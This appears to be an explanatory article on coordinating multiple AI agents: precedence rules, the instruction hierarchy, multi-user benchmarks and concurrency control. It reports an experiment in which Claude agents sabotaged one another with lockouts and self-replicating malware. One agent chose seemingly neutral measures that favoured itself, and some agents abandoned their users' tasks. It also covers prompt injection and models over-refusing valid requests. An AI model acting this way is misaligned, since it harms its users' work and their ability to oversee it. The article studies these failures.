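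Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether models mistake seniority for authority. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority followed responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 70.3% when titles and authority agreed. Three other models did about equally well in both conditions. The researchers recommend deriving authority from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent, partly because an assistant that defers to seniority could reinforce existing power inequalities.

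Another rule is to prefer the more specific instruction. This works well when both instructions come from one person. If Ana lets her agent edit the payments folder but tells it to leave the currency file alone, the second instruction is an exception to the first. The rule can be dangerous when the instructions come from different people. Suppose the security team stops all deployments at 16:00 because it suspects a break-in. "Deploy version 4f2a" is more specific than "deploy nothing", but an agent that followed it would defeat the purpose of the stop.

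Preferring the more recent instruction works when a single person has changed her mind, but between Ana and Ben it would favor whoever wrote last. Even with one person, messages can arrive out of order. If Ana approves a deployment at 16:15 and withdraws her approval at 16:40, a delayed summary of the approval might reach the release agent at 16:45. The agent has to go by when Ana gave each instruction, which a summary's arrival time doesn't show.

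The owner of a resource could also have the final say on its use. This is probably the best default between equals, but many actions involve several resources. Ana may be responsible for the payment service and another team for the server it runs on. If she wants to deploy during maintenance and that team wants the server left alone, each has the final say over only part of what the deployment needs. Giving each owner a veto would settle the question, but it could block an urgent fix for hours.

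An agent should probably use specificity and recency mainly to interpret one person's instructions, and use authority and ownership to resolve conflicts between instructions from different people. If authority and ownership don't settle the conflict, the agent should ask.

### From four ranks to many

Research on precedence in language models began with a simpler problem, in which one model receives text from several sources. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Wallace and colleagues formalised an order of priority among these sources in 2024, known as the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives one version of it:

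$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}.$$

A system message sets the general rules for a conversation, history is the earlier part of the conversation, and tool messages contain results such as web pages or emails. The symbol $\succ$ means "takes priority over". In this scheme, prompt injection is a failure of precedence in which text from a tool overrides the user or the system message.

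Later researchers tried to make models follow the order more reliably. Some added a signal to each piece of text to mark its source, and others trained models to ignore instructions inside data. Tests have also become broader. IHEval, for example, covers all four sources above. However, *IH-Benchmark* notes that IHEval's tool tasks use prepared messages, so the model doesn't choose and run the tools itself.

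A ranking also matters only once the model has decided that a piece of text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* shows that this decision depends on context. If a user wants a summary of her emails, an email asking for project details is material to summarise. In another task, the model might treat the same email as a request and send the details.

Four ranks are too few for a large group of agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a number to each instruction when the system runs. If two instructions conflict, the one with the lower number takes priority, or the later one if their numbers are the same. The software can set each number from the instruction's source, so the system can have as many ranks as it needs.

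A single ranking would suit a delegation chain in which the company ranks above Ana, and Ana above her agent. It doesn't suit Ana and Ben, because it must either place one above the other or give them the same number. If they have the same number, each has a reason to send the last message. A better representation would rank Ana first on the payment service and Ben first on the library, and give neither priority on some questions.

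### What developers tell their models about other agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The October 2025 version has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override, system instructions, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one it contradicts. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

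OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the same basic scheme. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the 18 August update and mention no change to the chain of command. The company says the Model Spec is partly a target and its models don't yet fully meet it.

Tool messages, the model's own messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. When a subagent's report reaches its orchestrator as a tool message, the orchestrator should therefore treat any commands in it as information. The same commands would have more authority if the software delivered them as a user message. Developers who connect agents thus decide how much authority a report has when they choose its message type, perhaps without realising it.

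OpenAI's rules also treat starting subagents as a high-risk activity that requires explicit authorisation. The delegating model must ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, stay within the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop. This covers the case where Ana changes her mind, although her new instruction still has to reach every subagent. If two users have equal rank, the rule about later instructions would, read literally, favour whoever wrote last.

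The model should ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action if the source of an instruction is unclear or the user may have made a mistake. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the model to follow the instructions on an internal web page, where an attacker has added instructions to disable a login safeguard. The model should question the added instructions despite the user's general permission. OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything.

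*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. As the commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* summarises the rule, Claude should follow instructions only if they come from principals.

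Under that rule, Ana's agent should treat a message from Ben's agent as information, unless Ana or the operator has given Ben's agent some authority over it. If Ben's agent writes "stop deploying", the message may contain a good reason to stop, but Ana's agent has no duty to obey. The rule doesn't settle a disagreement between two people who are both principals of the same agent.

### When one agent serves several users

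Yang and colleagues tested that situation with 26 models and simulated users. In one scenario, a chief executive wants the company to halt development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The model has to choose which requests to accept, given the users' authority levels and a common objective. If $A$ is the set of requests it accepts and $V$ the set it should accept, its score is

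$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}.$$

The score falls if the model accepts a wrong request or refuses a right one. A related test measured whether the model's output met the requirements of the requests it should follow, such as a word limit. In a second scenario, the model guarded confidential data and had to serve authorised users while refusing everyone else. In a third, it arranged a meeting among people with different availability. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

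| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Refusing unauthorised users | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
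| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

The best models usually chose the right requests when the rules were explicit. GPT-5.2 scored low largely because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused too much in the confidentiality test, where it almost never leaked protected data but often withheld it from people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 served authorised users better, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

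Most models carried out requests less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. When Yang and colleagues removed the competing requests from the conflict cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 73.6% to 66.5%. Disagreement may therefore not be the whole explanation, and the tasks in those cases may have been harder for these two models. Removing the competing requests did improve the accuracy of two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

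The researchers also gave four models a verified list of users, roles and authority levels, along with an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and had no clear effect on the other two, so putting a procedure like the one above into a prompt is not reliable by itself. Software should probably apply precedence rules before the model acts where it can, for example by blocking deployments during a security stop.

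Much of the difficulty in arranging meetings came from keeping track of separate people. When a single organiser answered for all participants, with the same calendars and constraints, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested.

*ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a planning system to the model to help with these tasks. The system divides the users' requests into small steps and records which steps depend on others. For example, if a decision requires someone's approval, getting that approval comes first. The model then carries out the steps in order, with the relevant rules and earlier results available at each one. The researchers compared each model's scores on the same benchmark with and without the system.

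| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing requests | 63.0 → 74.2 | 78.2 → 88.2 | 62.4 → 64.7 |
| Carrying them out | 58.7 → 73.4 | 81.2 → 83.8 | 63.5 → 81.8 |
| Refusing unauthorised users | 96.9 → 97.6 | 71.3 → 75.3 | 64.3 → 47.5 |
| Serving authorised users | 65.0 → 56.5 | 97.4 → 99.2 | 91.1 → 98.1 |
| Arranging meetings | 37.0 → 60.2 | 75.9 → 78.7 | 36.1 → 51.9 |
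| Average | 64.1 → 72.4 | 80.8 → 85.0 | 63.5 → 68.8 |

The averages rose by 4 to 8 points, but Qwen3-32B became much worse at protecting confidential data. A company could reasonably reject the system for that reason, however much it helps with meetings. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the order of steps lowered the average from 72.4 to 71.1, while removing most of the tools for finding and storing information lowered it to 67.1. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping better track of what people have said.

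The system also coped better with larger groups. Each additional user lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for choosing requests by 0.35 points with the system and 1.75 without it. But in a separate test of memory for group conversations, the system, again using GPT-4o-mini, correctly answered only 29% of questions about revised facts and decisions. An agent needs to know which decision is current to apply even the simplest rule about recent instructions.

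Both studies used simulated users and gave the model a clear ranking or list of permissions. Zhuang and colleagues did not test any leading models, and the gain was smallest for the strongest of the three models they did test. The results also concern a single agent that sees everyone's requests, whereas Ana's and Ben's agents each start with only one side's requests.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

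Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They worked on a shared machine for four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

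The agents soon found that something kept undoing their work. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs and disguised their own software as someone else's. Anthropic describes some of this software as self-replicating malware. Each agent was trying to complete an ordinary programming task, and none had been instructed to harm anyone.

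Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached an outcome within two hours.

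The figure for Mythos 5 makes its behaviour look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces and notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. At a real company, even a brief lockout could interrupt a service or destroy work.

The experiment was designed to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur, although Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. Copies of one model may also understand each other better than agents from different companies would, or make the same mistake at the same time. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the sabotage, but not the disagreement about the language.

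### Whether a truce serves the users

In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their harmful software, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. This serves the users fairly well. The work stops for a while, but the people who chose the three languages can learn of the conflict and decide what to do.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

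The tournament had some merit, since the backend could run in only one of the three languages and a measured comparison is better than hours of sabotage. If all three users cared mainly about speed, they might have chosen the same method. But they might have cared more about which language their staff knew, or about a contract with a customer. The agents had permission to migrate the code but no evident permission to abandon the migration to end their conflict. Although the tournament settled the conflict between the agents, their users' conflict remained unresolved.

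A truce should therefore be provisional until the users approve it. Agents can stop interfering with one another, restore what they have damaged, collect evidence and propose a solution. They shouldn't give up part of a user's task unless the assignment allows it. Anthropic's categories record how each conflict ended, so the 98% doesn't measure how often the users would have been satisfied.

### Ana's fix and Ben's upgrade

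Ana's and Ben's agents can follow the procedure without competing. A few minutes after 16:30, Ana's agent finds that Ben's upgrade in the main branch is blocking the deployment Ana approved.

This is a conflict between two principals, and none of the usual rules clearly settles it. Ana and Ben have equal authority, and both gave specific instructions. Ben's agent merged first, but that doesn't show whose work is more important. Ana is responsible for what goes live in the payment service, but the main branch belongs to the whole company.

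Ben wants the upgrade in the main branch by this afternoon but hasn't asked for it to go live today. Ana wants version 4f2a live and doesn't mind what the main branch contains. Her agent could satisfy both by deploying 4f2a from a separate branch, but that would conflict with the company's standing rule that deployments normally come only from main, which neither Ana nor Ben can waive. Suppose Carla is responsible for releases. Ana's agent could send her this message at 16:40, with copies to Ana and Ben.

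> Ana wants payment fix 4f2a live by 18:00, with nothing else changed. Ben's library upgrade has been in the main branch since 16:30, as he asked, so I can't deploy from main without including it. I recommend deploying 4f2a from a separate branch once its tests pass, which needs your permission. We would then have to add the fix to main and test it with the new library, or the next deployment could bring the double charges back. Alternatively, Ben could take his upgrade out until tomorrow, but we would need his agreement and probably another 40-minute test run. If I don't hear from you by 17:10, I will leave production alone and tell Ana that the fix will not go live today. Some customers may then be charged twice tonight.

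The last paragraph follows Ana's assignment, in which she tells her agent to leave production alone if it can't meet the deadline. If double charges were frequent, Ana might prefer a different default, such as taking the payment page offline, but her agent would need her permission for that too.

Ana and Ben could have saved Carla the trouble by comparing their assignments at 14:00. Adding one sentence to both assignments would have been enough: "If an urgent fix and a planned upgrade affect the same service, the upgrade waits until the fix is live." That rule would work this afternoon, but they would need another for days when both call their work urgent.

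## Preventing agents from overwriting or blocking one another

Agents can ruin each other's work by acting at the wrong moment, even when their users' instructions are compatible. A race condition is a fault that makes the result depend on the order in which agents happen to read and write. The usual protections make agents wait for one another, which can slow or stop the work.

### Lost updates and stale reads

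Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents edit the same copy of a file, and both read it at 14:10. Ana's agent adds a check for repeated payments and saves the whole file at 14:30. Ben's agent, still working from the 14:10 text, adapts the file to the new library and saves its version at 14:32. The second save erases Ana's check, which is called a lost update, and neither agent gets an error message.

A stale read can cause damage even when agents write to different files. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent communication failures between agents are timing faults of this kind. In one example, an agent reads a file of shared functions, and while it is writing code that calls one of them, another agent renames that function. Both agents have done their tasks correctly, but the new code calls a function that no longer exists.

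A test would quickly catch that error. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a less visible one on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version, and a repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. Another agent had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later receive a little customer traffic. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the canary agent copied the bad version before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the bad version.

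If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right version. A concurrent run is serializable if its result matches what the same agents could have produced by working one at a time, in some order. This run fails that standard even though the two agents never wrote to the same object, so dividing up the files that agents may change is not enough. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a stricter test. If $R$ is what a task reads and $W$ what it writes, tasks $A$ and $B$ are independent if

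$$W_A \cap (R_B \cup W_B) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W_B \cap (R_A \cup W_A) = \varnothing.$$

Neither task may write anything that the other reads or writes. Tasks that meet this condition can still clash if both rely on a shared rule that is still changing, such as whether the code stores prices in euros or cents.

### Deadlock and the dining philosophers

Suppose Ana's agent has reserved the test runner and is waiting for the payments folder, while Ben's agent has reserved the folder and is waiting for the test runner. Neither can continue. A deadlock like this requires four conditions:

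- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use each resource.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent.
- Circular wait: each agent waits for something that the next one holds, all the way round a circle.

Removing any one of these prevents deadlock. For example, agents could reserve everything they need in one step, or a supervisor could take the test runner back. Often the simplest remedy is to have every agent acquire resources in the same fixed order. If the resources are numbered and every agent takes lower numbers first, an agent only waits for a resource with a higher number than those it holds. A circle of waiting agents is then impossible, because the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to where they started.

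The classic illustration is Edsger Dijkstra's dining-philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, first published in February 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. On each turn, five copies of a model chose simultaneously whether to take a fork, put down their forks or wait. The deadlock rate ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random choices. Since Gemini deadlocked most often, the researchers used it to test which changes would reduce deadlocks.

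| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Episodes with deadlock | Meals per turn, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five turns | 90.0% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| An instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.275 |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.733 |

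A single round of messages made almost no difference. Each philosopher could still change its move after reading the others' plans, but it couldn't tell them about the change before everyone acted. Three rounds apparently let the philosophers agree on different moves, but required four to five times as many model calls.

The fixed order worked without any messages. Even-numbered philosophers took the fork on their right first, and odd-numbered ones took the fork on their left, so they could never all hold the fork on the same side. The rule took one paragraph of the prompt. Of all the conditions in the table, it produced the most meals but distributed them least evenly.

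Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested most of the changes in only 20 episodes each, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. They ran these comparisons on a single model, which is now old. They also define deadlock broadly. Their definition includes episodes that run out of time and any turn that ends with every fork taken and nobody holding two, even though a philosopher could still put one down. Doubling the number of philosophers to ten lowered Gemini's deadlock rate to 10%, so a larger group doesn't necessarily deadlock more often.

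### Why agents differ from database transactions

Databases have dealt with these problems for decades. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all. It usually lasts milliseconds, so it loses little time if it has to wait for another transaction or start again.

An agent may think for minutes between reading a file and changing it, which gives other agents far more time to interfere. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that faster models would reduce conflicts by shortening tasks. Waiting for another agent also takes longer, and every restart means paying for the model's work again.

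An agent's reads are also hard to list. A database query specifies the records it needs, but a coding agent may search a whole repository and rely on one line of it, or use something it read an hour ago that is still in its context. Software that checks for conflicts will find them almost everywhere if it treats every file the agent has opened as essential, but it will miss some that matter if it ignores older reads.

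Finally, a database can hold changes back until a transaction is complete, or restore the old values if it fails. An agent repairing a live service often can't hold a change back, because it has to make the change to see whether it works. By the time another agent finds a conflict, customers may already have used the service or the agent may have sent emails, and restoring the old values wouldn't undo either.

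### Claiming a task

The simplest protection is to stop agents from starting the same work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 of Anthropic's agents avoided this in early 2026 while writing a compiler for the programming language C. Each agent had its own copy of the code.

1. The agent chooses a task and adds a text file with the task's name, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`.
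2. It sends the file to the shared repository through git, a version-control system. If another agent has already claimed the task, git reports a conflict and the agent has to choose a different one.
3. It does the work, merges the other agents' changes into its copy and sends the result back.
4. It deletes its claim.

Checking whether a task is claimed and claiming it have to be a single operation, as with deductions from a token balance. Git ensures this by rejecting an update that isn't based on the latest shared version. For agents on a single machine, the UT Austin slides suggest creating a folder with the task's name, because the operating system lets only one agent create it.

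The agents took nearly 2,000 sessions, costing just under $20,000, to write a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Claiming a task stopped other agents from choosing it but not from editing the same code, so merge conflicts were frequent. Carlini reports that the agents usually resolved them.

Claims also worked only while there were separate tasks to claim. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new compiler. Each agent then found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took additional tests.

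Agents running on the same model are especially likely to compete for the same task. In an early version of Anthropic's experiment with swarms that build a game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in git) with the same name. If Ana's agent starts four subagents with the same brief, it would do better to assign each one a task than to let them choose.

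### Holding a lock

A lock reserves a resource while an agent uses it. A shared lock lets several agents read at once, while an exclusive lock lets only one agent write. In two-phase locking, a standard database method, a transaction takes the locks it needs and holds them until it finishes.

Locking a file for an agent's whole task can be very slow. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both need to change the payment settings file, and each plans for 20 minutes and writes for one. If Ana's agent locks the file throughout, Ben's agent can't start until 21 minutes have passed, and it finishes after 42.

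Locking the file only for the minute of writing would let Ben's agent finish after 22 minutes. But the agent would have planned its change from the old settings, and it could erase Ana's change. If both agents instead hold shared locks while they plan, neither can start writing until the other releases its lock, which is a deadlock.

Agents also use locks badly. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a programming-tool company, in which agents coordinated through a shared file with a lock. Some kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later put the figure at one to three and added that more prompting didn't help. These are Cursor's accounts of its own system and lack detailed measurements, but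 they are a good reason to let software take and release locks automatically.

Software that manages locks also has to handle an agent that crashes while holding one. The usual solution is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. But an agent may still be working when its lease runs out. If Ana's agent has a 15-minute lease and writes after 20 minutes, Ben's agent may already hold the next one. The software can number the leases and refuse any write that comes with an old number.

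Locks that cover less reduce waiting, because two agents can change different functions in a file at the same time if each locks only the one it is changing. But the software then has more locks to manage, and an agent can still rely on an old version of a function it hasn't locked.

### Checking at the end and trying again

Under optimistic control, agents work without waiting. Before an agent's change takes effect, software checks whether anything the agent relied on has changed since the agent read it. If so, the software rejects the change and the agent starts again.

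In the settings example, both agents spend 20 minutes planning and one minute preparing their changes. Ana's change goes through after 21 minutes, but Ben's agent fails the check and has to repeat all its work. It finishes after 42 minutes, the same as under the lock, but uses more tokens.

Retrying is more attractive when conflicts are rare. If the chance of a conflict is $q$, Ben's agent finishes after an average of $21 + 21q$ minutes. At 10%, that is about 23 minutes, compared with 42 under the lock. But when many agents conflict constantly, they repeat a lot of work. If five agents try to change the same file and only one succeeds in each round, they need 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 attempts, or 315 minutes of work, while taking turns would need 105.

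*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a system from May that makes this check without asking agents to list what they have read. Agents get shared data from a server, which logs each item and version it sends them. When an agent submits a change, the server rejects it if any other item the agent read has since changed. In Khan's example, one agent switches a project to a different database while two others are writing code for the old one. The server rejects the two agents' changes, and they have to read the new plan and adapt.

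In a test where agents planned data systems with the check off, 590 of 639 changes involved a diverged view of the shared data, compared with none of 638 with the check on. In a separate test with more than 427,000 conflicts, the server never let one agent silently overwrite another's work.

These results cover only reads that the server can detect. In Khan's main test, it detected 26.1% of the references that agents made to shared data within a single step. The rest came from the agents' conversation history. Keeping the log for a whole session captured many more, but Khan estimates that it still captured less than 70% of the reads that influenced an agent's work.

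Preventing conflicts also didn't always improve the result. When each agent wrote to its own item, the combined work was coherent whether or not the agents had used old data. When several agents wrote one text, a language model judge found contradictions in every text written with S-Bus and in 85.6% of those written without it. Khan explains that S-Bus preserved every agent's contributions, including those that contradicted each other. Without it, later agents had overwritten some of the contradictions. For shared writing, a single editor would probably work better.

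Cursor also tried optimistic control after its difficulties with locks. Lin found it simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Progress improved when Cursor assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out individual tasks.

### Working on separate copies

Coding agents can avoid interfering with each other's unfinished work by using separate copies of the repository. Yang, Li and colleagues cite results from the CAID system, in which a single agent scored 57.2%, agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5%, and agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, so adding agents helped only when they had their own copies.

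The difficulty then comes when the copies are merged. Git can detect that two agents changed the same line, but it will accept a merge in which one agent renames a function and another calls it by its old name in a different file. Experiments by Mediratta and colleagues showed that two changes can each pass their own tests and still fail together, so a team should test the merged version as well as each copy.

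Merging can also become a bottleneck. Cursor's system had an "integrator" agent that checked and combined all the changes, but it couldn't keep up with hundreds of workers. Lin reports that the company removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The system reached a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Requiring every commit to be completely correct had slowed the system down, because many agents tried to fix the same small error. The company instead accepted a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests keeping a separate branch that an agent regularly repairs before a release.

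That compromise suited a research project to build a web browser. It would be riskier for Ana, whose company deploys payment code directly from the main branch.

Models differed in how they handled shared code when Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic varied the swarms from 10 to 80 agents and measured how many of their pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main code) were merged, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

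Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, especially in large swarms. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed only a small part of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

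Telling the agents which roles to fill, or appointing one of them as chief executive, made little difference. All the games were also bad, with confusing controls and rules that were hard to learn. A high merge rate therefore shows that changes are getting through, but not that the product is good. Agents can also achieve a high merge rate by avoiding each other, which works until a task requires several of them to change the same code.

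### Telling an agent what has changed

A failed check normally makes an agent start over, even if only one line of its plan is out of date. Under advisory control, the agent instead receives a notice of what changed, decides whether it matters and fixes only the affected part.

If Ben's agent learns after 21 minutes that Ana's change affects its settings and needs five minutes for the repair, it finishes after 26.

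| Method | Ana's agent finishes | Ben's agent finishes | Cost of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock held throughout | 21 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes of waiting |
| Check and retry | 21 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes of repeated work |
| Notice and repair | 21 minutes | 26 minutes | 5 minutes of repair |

CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues presented in June, puts this idea into practice. Software between the agents and their tools follows these steps:

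1. Before the work starts, it puts the agents in order, for example Ana's before Ben's. Both still work at the same time.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. When an agent reads something, the software returns the version that fits its place in the order, so Ana's agent doesn't see changes by Ben's.
3. Changes normally take effect immediately. If Ana's agent changes something that Ben's has already read, Ben's agent gets a notice.
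4. Ben's agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If so, it corrects the actions that depended on the old value.
5. If changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes the later agent's change where necessary and applies the earlier agent's first.

The fixed order prevents agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ and another must set $y$ to half of $x$. If each gets a notice whenever the other makes a change, they will keep halving the numbers. In CoAgent, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the later agent makes its correction and stops.

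In the canary case, the repair agent's change triggered a notice to the canary agent, which then corrected the software version and left the rest of its work unchanged. Doing the two tasks one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With CoAgent they took 32.8 seconds, compared with 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with retries. With no coordination they took 31.8 seconds, but the result was wrong.

The researchers ran each method ten times on each of ten such pairs of tasks, five from simulated office work and five from a live cluster.

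| Method | Speed compared with one task at a time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times as fast | Only 13% of trials were correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | An average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check and retry | 0.93 times | An average of 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of one task at a time |

Compared with doing one task at a time, CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens and retrying used 1.83 times as many. Locks and retries did badly partly because the agents read so much at the start that each had locked, or depended on, many things the other needed to change.

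Lyu and colleagues designed the second task in each pair to cause a conflict, so the table doesn't show how much time CoAgent would save in ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time in this comparison. Their proof that the result is serializable assumes agents always understand which notices matter, but in five of the 100 CoAgent trials an agent misjudged a notice. That error rate is too high for payments unless something else checks the result.

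Another limitation is that every tool has to declare what it reads and writes. Agents often use a general command line, which can do almost anything and makes no such declaration. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent that builds suitable tools on request. Of 71 test tasks, an agent with these tools solved 63 and one with only the command line solved 45. This suggests that the tools were useful, but it isn't evidence for advisory control, because the test didn't examine conflicts between agents.

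### Compensating for steps that have already taken effect

CoAgent can put changes in the right order only if it can undo them. It borrows a method from sagas, which database researchers proposed in 1987 for long transactions. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$ that reverses its effect. If the work has to stop after step $k$, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

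$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

The compensating action has to be ready before the step is taken, because the step may destroy the information needed to reverse it. CoAgent's tools therefore have one part that saves whatever a reversal will need, one that makes the change, and one that can restore the earlier state. For example, the tool copies a database before deleting it. In the test with 71 tasks, all 12 tools that could change the cluster had a working reversal.

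Reversing a change can also cause a lost update. Suppose Ana's agent changes the payment settings at 14:30 and Ben's agent changes them again at 14:40. If Ana's agent then restores the whole file from before 14:30, it deletes Ben's change too. CoAgent handles this by first undoing the changes of agents later in the order. Repeating a change can also cause errors, depending on the type of change. Setting a limit to 500 twice has the same result as doing it once, but adding 500 twice does not, so software has to check which kind of change it is repeating.

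Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot truly be undone. CoAgent delays only these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished, so that no conflicting change can arrive afterwards.

Other actions can be compensated for but not erased. If Ana's agent deploys a bad fix, it can restore the previous version within minutes, but some customers may already have paid twice. They would need refunds, which Ana has forbidden her agent to issue. Before the deployment starts, she should therefore make sure that someone authorized to issue refunds will be available. An assignment that allows an action should also specify who can correct its consequences.

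### Which method suits which resource

The best method depends on how long an agent needs the resource, whether it can work on a copy, and how hard mistakes are to correct.

| Resource | Suitable method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A list of separate tasks | Claims | Let claims expire, and assign tasks if similar agents keep choosing the same one |
| A test runner or other machine that handles one job at a time | A short lock | Take the lock when the job is ready, not while planning it |
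| Several resources that an agent needs at once | Locks in a fixed order | Let software enforce the order |
| Source code | Separate copies, merged later | Test the merged version |
| Calendar entries, settings and other small records | Check and retry | Tell the agent what changed, and use a queue if conflicts are frequent |
| A live service that agents can't copy | Advisory control with compensating actions | Check the final state, since agents may misjudge a notice |
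| A text that needs one consistent argument | A single editor | Let other agents send suggestions instead of changing the text |
| Payments, emails and other final actions | Wait until related work has finished, then act once | Require approval for the exact action |

Ana and Ben need several of these. Their agents should work on separate copies of the payment code, and Ben's agent should send a notice when the upgrade changes a function that Ana's fix uses. Each agent should lock the test runner only during its own 40-minute run. Whoever merges second should run the full test suite on the combined code. The lock prevents two runs from colliding, but if only one more run fits before 18:00, someone still has to decide who gets it.

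## Dividing budgets, compute and other scarce resources

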